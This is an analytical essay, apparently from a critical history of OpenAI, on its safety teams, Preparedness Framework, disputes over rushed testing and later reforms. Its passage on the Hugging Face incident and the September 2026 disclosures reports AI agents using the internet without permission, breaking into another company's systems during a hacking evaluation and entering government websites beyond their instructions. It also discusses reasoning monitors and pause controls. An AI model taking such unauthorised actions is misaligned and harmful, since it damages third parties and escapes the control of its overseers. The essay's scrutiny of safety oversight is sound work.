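Daniel Kokotajlo, who had refused to sign his exit agreement, told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that by August 2024 only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. Those who had left included John Schulman, another co-founder, and the researchers Collin Burns and Jeffrey Wu. Kokotajlo had left in April, so his count probably relied on former colleagues, and it depends on whom he classed as working on AGI safety. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with "people sort of individually giving up". He suspected that many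 shared his belief that OpenAI was close to AGI and not ready for it, but said he could not speak for all of them.

Some AI researchers would have considered the losses unimportant. Goldman cites Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who think fears that AI threatens humanity are overblown, and reports the view that AGI is decades away. This is a serious objection to the whole field, but OpenAI could hardly use it, because it had justified the Superalignment team by saying that superintelligence might arrive within the decade.

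Miles Brundage, the senior adviser for AGI readiness, left in October 2024. He said his research would have more impact outside the company, according to *OpenAI 2024-2025*, a critical history of the period (digidai, 2026). OpenAI also dissolved the AGI Readiness team. Brundage's reason is compatible with frustration at OpenAI, but it is not an accusation like Leike's, so counting both departures as protests would overstate the case.

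### One safety team or many

Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike on X, thanking him and writing that OpenAI had to keep raising the level of its safety work "to match the stakes of each new model". They wanted a tight feedback loop, rigorous testing and "harmony of safety and capabilities". Kahn took this to mean putting much more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical ways to make future models safe.

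It makes sense to test each release carefully, because researchers can learn from a model that exists, and the Superalignment team had itself planned to study many of its problems on current models. But the team was founded on the argument that human supervision would fail once AI became much more capable than people. Tests of each release show how that release behaves, but they may give little warning if they stop working on more capable models. Altman and Brockman's reply did not explain what had changed since OpenAI made that argument.

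OpenAI's decision to move the researchers into its wider research division had some support outside the company. Several AI safety experts told The Information, a technology news site, that separating the Superalignment team from the rest of research might have been a mistake, partly because it encouraged an "us-versus-them" attitude. A safety researcher who works beside the people training a model can notice a problem early and may get it fixed without a dispute. The flex requests suggest that a team that has to ask others for chips may not get them.

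That history also supports the opposite conclusion. When a separate team doesn't get its compute, its leader can name the shortfall and resign over it, as Leike did. When safety researchers are spread across many projects, everyone, including the board, has a much harder time knowing how much OpenAI spends on safety. Their managers also have models to finish. The Information's reporter noted that the new structure seemed to put more power directly under Altman. A separate team with a guaranteed budget, whose members worked closely with the model developers, might have avoided both problems. The Superalignment team was fairly close to that on paper, but nobody enforced the guarantee.

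Calvin French-Owen, who had just left OpenAI, gave a more favourable picture of the staff in July 2025. The blogger Willison (2025) noted that French-Owen had been there for just over a year, while the company grew from 1,000 to 3,000 people. French-Owen wrote that safety was "more of a thing" than readers of OpenAI's critics might guess, and that many people were developing safety systems. Most of the work he saw dealt with practical risks, including hate speech, self-harm, political manipulation, biological weapons and prompt injection, in which hidden instructions hijack a model. Some people worked on theoretical risks, such as an intelligence explosion or power-seeking AI, but these were not the focus. He added that OpenAI had not published most of its safety work and should release more of it.

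French-Owen is the kind of witness the archive mostly lacks, but he joined OpenAI at about the time the Superalignment team closed, so he could not compare the company before and after. His account also fits part of the critics' case, which was that OpenAI was neglecting the control of future, far more capable AI. He too found that most of the effort went elsewhere.

An OpenAI researcher who posts as roon gave a stronger defence in 2026, after The New Yorker's article. He wrote that the alignment team still existed, that he was on it, and that it was among the company's largest and "most compute rich" research programmes. The team looked for deceptive behaviour, trained models to confess and monitored their written reasoning. He considered this work as relevant to existential safety as the Superalignment team's. He also argued that teams usually dissolve for reasons that have more to do with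 people than with the team's function. roon is a current employee and gave no figures, but his account is direct testimony that the work survived. thezvi, who reprinted the exchange, accepted that OpenAI does a good deal of alignment work, but thought most of it improved current and near-future models and was not a viable way to align superintelligence.

If roon is right about 2026, that would weaken the claim that OpenAI gave up on alignment when it closed the team, but it would not show that OpenAI kept its promise in 2023 and 2024.

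### Where the work went

In September 2024 OpenAI created a Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam, the researcher who had criticised the right-to-warn letter. The team's job was to promote OpenAI's mission, and it had seven members when OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. Some later reports, misleadingly, treat it as the Superalignment team's successor; Gizmodo wrote that it "seems to have been" one. Disbanding it was a loss to the work of promoting the mission, but the Superalignment team's technical programme had already closed. Achiam became "chief futurist" and resigned in July.

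OpenAI still described alignment research as a large part of its work. When it announced a grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent researchers, it wrote that much of its internal alignment research went into methods that could keep pace with more capable models. It again called for safety work to be "tightly integrated" with the rest of its work.

OpenAI went further in July 2026, when it merged its safety and research teams under Mia Glaese, the head of alignment, who became vice president of research and safety. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) reported that Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems since 2024, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the change would give safety staff "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly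 leaving as part of company reorganization* (2026). This repeats the 2024 argument for spreading safety staff out but adds a more specific promise. If the merger works, safety staff should be able to point to launches that they changed.

Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, also left in July, and the departure of Chloé Bakalar, the head of ethics, became public in August. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models were in a "messy reorganization" just as the models' escape and hacking came to light. A source told Axios that the wider executive departures were an overdue effort to clear out underperforming leaders. That may be true of some of them, but outsiders cannot tell from it why any particular safety leader left.

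In August the Financial Times reported that at the end of July OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI denied this. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, found no dispute that senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, divided by subject, but objected that no single team now had an overall view of the risks. OpenAI replied that its leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI that improves itself all reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety.

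## Reports of rushed safety testing

The Preparedness team applied the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's own rules for testing models. Those rules are the best standard for judging the charge in The OpenAI Files that OpenAI rushed its tests, because the company chose them.

### What the framework requires

OpenAI introduced its *Preparedness Framework* in December 2023 (OpenAI, 2023) and replaced it with a second version in April 2025 (OpenAI, 2025). The framework deals only with "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2025 version tracks three abilities that could lead to such harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. Each ability has two thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it makes an existing danger significantly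 worse, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and Critical if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI may not release a High model without adequate safeguards, and a Critical model needs them even during development.

Before a release, staff run automated tests with preset scores that suggest when a model may have crossed a threshold. They use the strongest settings and a version that almost never refuses, to approximate what a determined attacker could get out of the model. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, which can accept them or ask for a "deep dive", such as a study with human experts or an outside evaluator. The group also judges the safeguards and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees their decision. For major releases, the company promises to publish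 what it tested, what it found and why it went ahead, normally in a system card.

Critics who call OpenAI's safety testing "rushed" have meant that testers had too little time, that they tested an unfinished version, or that OpenAI published the results late or not at all. The testing rules set no minimum number of days, so the word cannot mean that OpenAI broke a time limit.

### From the India trial to GPT-4o

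The earliest episode dates from 2022, before the framework existed. OpenAI and Microsoft had a joint safety board to review major new models before release. Daniel Kokotajlo told The New York Times that Microsoft tested an early GPT-4 in its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval, and that the board did nothing to stop the wider release when it found out. After an initial denial, Microsoft confirmed that it had used an early version without the board's prior review. That confirmation makes this one of the best-supported reports, but it concerns a review that Microsoft skipped, and OpenAI's share of the blame depends on Kokotajlo's account of how the board responded.

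In July 2024, The Washington Post reported, citing anonymous sources, that OpenAI had fixed a May launch date for GPT-4o and that staff had squeezed the company's own tests under the framework into a single week. Invitations to the launch party went out before testing began. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. A member of the Preparedness team told the newspaper that a week had been enough to complete the tests.

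The party shows only that OpenAI expected the model to pass, and the company may have had good reason to. The fixed date is more worrying, because testers who needed more time would have had to ask their leaders to postpone a launch.

Five senators cited the Post's report in a letter to Altman, published by Senator Schatz's office (2024), and asked whether independent experts could test OpenAI's systems before release. OpenAI later wrote that it had supported independent evaluations of early model versions before launch since GPT-4. But METR and another outside evaluator, Apollo Research, assessed GPT-4o only after its text version was public. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates its GPT-4o evaluation to 7 August 2024, almost three months after the launch.

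### April 2025

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing from months to days. A person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that they had six months, and that some dangerous abilities were discovered only after two. Some testers of o3, a model OpenAI was about to release, had less than a week. The newspaper also reported a complaint that OpenAI tested earlier versions of its models than the ones it released. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient and that the versions it tested were essentially the same as the final ones. An OpenAI spokesperson told Obsolete, a newsletter on AI and capitalism, that the company's safety practices were still "really rigorous".

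OpenAI gave more detail to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, saying that outside testers of o3 had received both early versions and the final launch candidates. If so, they tested the finished model, but OpenAI did not say how many days they had with it.

Days after the Financial Times story, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was "not a frontier model". The second version of the framework, published the next day, requires OpenAI to test every frontier model, but smaller updates only if their abilities jump unexpectedly. The exemption is reasonable for a minor update, though OpenAI decides which models qualify. The missing system card means that OpenAI published no results, but it may still have run tests.

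OpenAI's handling of Deep Research, a web-searching tool, is a clearer lapse. The company released it weeks before publishing a safety report on it. Obsolete noted that OpenAI described the product as a frontier model in that report. Both dates are public, so anyone can confirm the delay without relying on an anonymous source.

OpenAI published the new framework shortly after Obsolete asked about a leadership change at Preparedness. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run the team since July 2024, had left the post weeks earlier to work on healthcare applications, and OpenAI had not announced the change. OpenAI said it had brought all safety governance under the Safety Advisory Group, but the framework does not name the group's members. A former employee told Obsolete that safety procedures were hard to follow even from inside the company, saying, "I could never really tell what we had promised."

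Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that experts disagreed about the revision. OpenAI stopped testing models for their ability to persuade and manipulate people, and would instead rely on its terms of service and monitoring. Oren Etzioni, the former head of the Allen Institute for AI, called this a mistake. A safety researcher outside OpenAI thought it was reasonable because persuasion is hard to measure before release.

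Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, welcomed the update overall but objected that OpenAI had dropped a promise to test versions of its models fine-tuned, or trained further, for dangerous tasks. The new text's description of testing gives fine-tuning as an example of what testers might do if OpenAI plans to release a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The change is relevant to rushed testing because training a special version takes extra time that a ready-made test doesn't require.

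Other critics predicted a race to the bottom, because OpenAI could now relax its requirements if a rival released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. To do so, OpenAI would have to find that the change did not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. But OpenAI would make these judgements itself, while competing with that rival.

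### Does less time mean worse tests?

OpenAI's defence is plausible. Automated tests can replace some work that used to take experts weeks, and staff can reuse them on the next model. The company was also releasing models more often and in smaller steps, so testers already knew a good deal about each one from its predecessor. GPT-4's testers knew much less about their model beforehand, so the six months they spent testing it are a poor standard for every later release.

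The automated tests measure only proxies for dangerous abilities, and under the framework OpenAI relies on deep dives to check the results. If it cut the deep dives to save time, it lost its way of knowing whether the automated tests worked.

Rushed testing also tends to underestimate a model's abilities, which is more dangerous than overestimating them. Testers look for the most a model can do, and they usually find more when they work longer. OpenAI accepts this and treats any round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities. METR had relatively little time with o3 and wrote that it expected better performance was possible "with more elicitation effort", meaning more work to draw out the model's abilities. TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test* also reports METR's view that testing before release is not enough on its own to manage the risks.

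METR made these remarks under its own name, although it depends on AI companies for access, so they count for more than an anonymous complaint. They describe an outside group's experience, however, and OpenAI's own testers may have had longer. Records that OpenAI holds could show whether it had become efficient or merely hasty:

| Record | Would suggest efficiency | Would suggest haste |
|---|---|---|
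| Date and model version of each test | Staff tested the final version before leaders decided to launch | Tests covered older versions or ended after the decision |
| Automated results beside deep dives | The two agree | Deep dives find abilities the automated tests missed, or OpenAI no longer runs them |
| Requests for more time | Leaders postponed some launches | Leaders refused, or testers did not dare to ask |
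| Dangerous abilities found after release | No more common than before | More common as testing got shorter |

Few of these records are public. Zico Kolter testified that the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally requested a delay. His testimony shows that the board could delay a launch, but not whether an ordinary tester could.

Outside testers have since gained better access. In June 2026, METR (2026) had access to the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, a version without guardrails, and the model's unedited reasoning. But OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post, so the absence of a complaint about time would be weak evidence that METR had enough. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whole companies, including their most capable internal models, which the public could not yet use. METR plans to repeat the exercise at intervals that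 do not depend on releases, which removes the pressure of a launch date.

### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI's most serious known failure involved AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. In July 2026, during an internal evaluation of their hacking ability, its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Longer testing would not have prevented this, because the testing itself had become dangerous.

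OpenAI had several chances to notice the problem. In May an internal team saw agents using the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced the activity to the agents but decided they did not need to stop the evaluation, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*. The breach peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. OpenAI did not find evidence that its agents were responsible until 20 July, Forlini reported.

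OpenAI also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It later said it had concentrated them on training runs and on models its staff were using, which it considered the greater risks. That judgement was bad, but not in itself hurried. The company conceded that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Hindsight is a fair excuse for the staff on call in June, but a weaker one for the company, because one of its teams had already seen related behaviour a month before.

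The independent groups METR and Redwood Research reviewed the incident at OpenAI's request, with access to staff and about 1,300 agent transcripts. But OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The May observation and the June decision, which matter most to a charge of carelessness, fall outside that period, so the public depends largely on OpenAI's own account of them. Anthropic and Meta have since disclosed that their models also hacked real systems during testing, which suggests that other companies also contained their models poorly.

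Pressure to ship is harder to establish as a cause. The most direct testimony about pace comes from David Robinson, who says he led the writing of the safety reports for OpenAI's major launches. He resigned and published an essay in The Atlantic, which Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes via TechCrunch. Robinson wrote that he and his colleagues "were so busy sprinting" that they seldom had the chance to consider big changes. He argued that OpenAI's habit of releasing models and fixing problems as they appear "guarantees periodic failures", and that these failures grow as the models become more capable. He wanted AI companies to work more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of redundancy and slow planning, and said he had never met a colleague who had experience keeping such systems safe.

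Robinson is a better witness than the unnamed employees of 2024 and 2025 because he had been at OpenAI for three and a half years and worked on the documents in which it justified its releases. But in the published quotations, he identifies no test that OpenAI skipped and no launch that it should have stopped. Lacking time for reform is also different from lacking time for tests, even if the same workload causes both. OpenAI answered that it was improving its safeguards, and that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

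### What OpenAI changed in 2026

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that an upcoming model, Astra, had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI slowed the model's development and stopped internal work that did not meet stricter security rules.

Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error part of training, for the company's latest models. Its largest planned run remained on hold. OpenAI also extended its monitoring to every evaluation in which its stronger models use tools. If staff receive a top-priority alert and cannot establish within 30 minutes that it is false, they should now pause the activity, whereas in June the evaluation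 continued. OpenAI estimated that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

The delay to GPT-6 Astra was short. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reports that the model had launched by 11 September. Later that month OpenAI disclosed that agents had exceeded their instructions, in some cases by entering government websites without authorisation. It then paused training of its most advanced models again, and said it would resume only once it was confident it had additional safeguards. On 28 September it held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent at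 finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour.

The best evidence against the charge of haste is that OpenAI postponed a flagship model one day before its annual developers' conference, after its researchers objected. But this happened in 2026, after a public scandal, so it cannot show how OpenAI treated similar objections to GPT-4o or o3.

Other changes apply before a model is ready for release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document safety before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally they would write a safety case, the kind of structured argument from evidence used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds reviews before a model moves from research to staff use and before release. Training now runs without live internet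 access, and a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The Hugging Face incident exposed a weakness that these checks address and that a system card written at launch could not. But OpenAI still calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and its own staff run the reviews.

Altman had promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics said that the November programme of embedded outside assessors offers much less. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved approaches Apollo Research, the assessors must involve OpenAI before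 any substantive conversation. That would discourage the kind of employee who once spoke anonymously to newspapers about rushed tests. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen their access.

### The attorneys general's terms

OpenAI adopted most of these reforms voluntarily and could drop them. Its October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware is harder to abandon and gives the Safety and Security Committee the power to halt a release. The committee has also become more independent of management. Altman was a member when OpenAI created it in May 2024, but he had left by September, when Kolter became its chair.

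Not For Private Gain found some evidence that the committee was doing its job, but doubted that it was exercising the oversight the agreement intended. OpenAI has not published its definition of the "safety and security" decisions that need the committee's approval. It is also not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings of May and June 2026. If nobody did, the committee could not use its power to intervene when it was most needed.

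Not For Private Gain also called OpenAI's compliance with the Preparedness Framework inconsistent. In September 2026 the framework's text was 17 months old, although OpenAI had promised to review it at least once a year. The framework requires OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. OpenAI had not added any to the framework when it restarted its largest training run and prepared to release Astra, and Not For Private Gain objected that the company was improvising them. OpenAI could answer that it had only said Astra *may* be Critical, and that it had imposed stricter controls. That is a fair reading of the words, but the framework was supposed to settle such questions before a model came close to the threshold.

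Another dispute is about which rules legally bind OpenAI. In May 2026 it published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to comply with California's SB 53 and European rules. Not For Private Gain considers this a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework because it omits the duty to stop developing a Critical model and barely covers models that only staff use. OpenAI (2026) maintains that the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation of its approach and goes beyond what the law requires. Both can be right, but OpenAI would then risk a penalty under SB 53 for breaking the weaker new framework but not the Preparedness Framework.

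*OpenAI Report Card*, the critics' assessment after one year, concluded that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control but not their intent. It also noted that California's attorney general was investigating the Hugging Face incident, and that OpenAI had since urged the state's governor to strengthen SB 53 with shutdown controls and independent audits. The 2025 agreement requires OpenAI to publish a yearly report on its progress towards its mission. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose in the first report when and how the committee delayed models, and the committee's role in the decisions that led to the breach.
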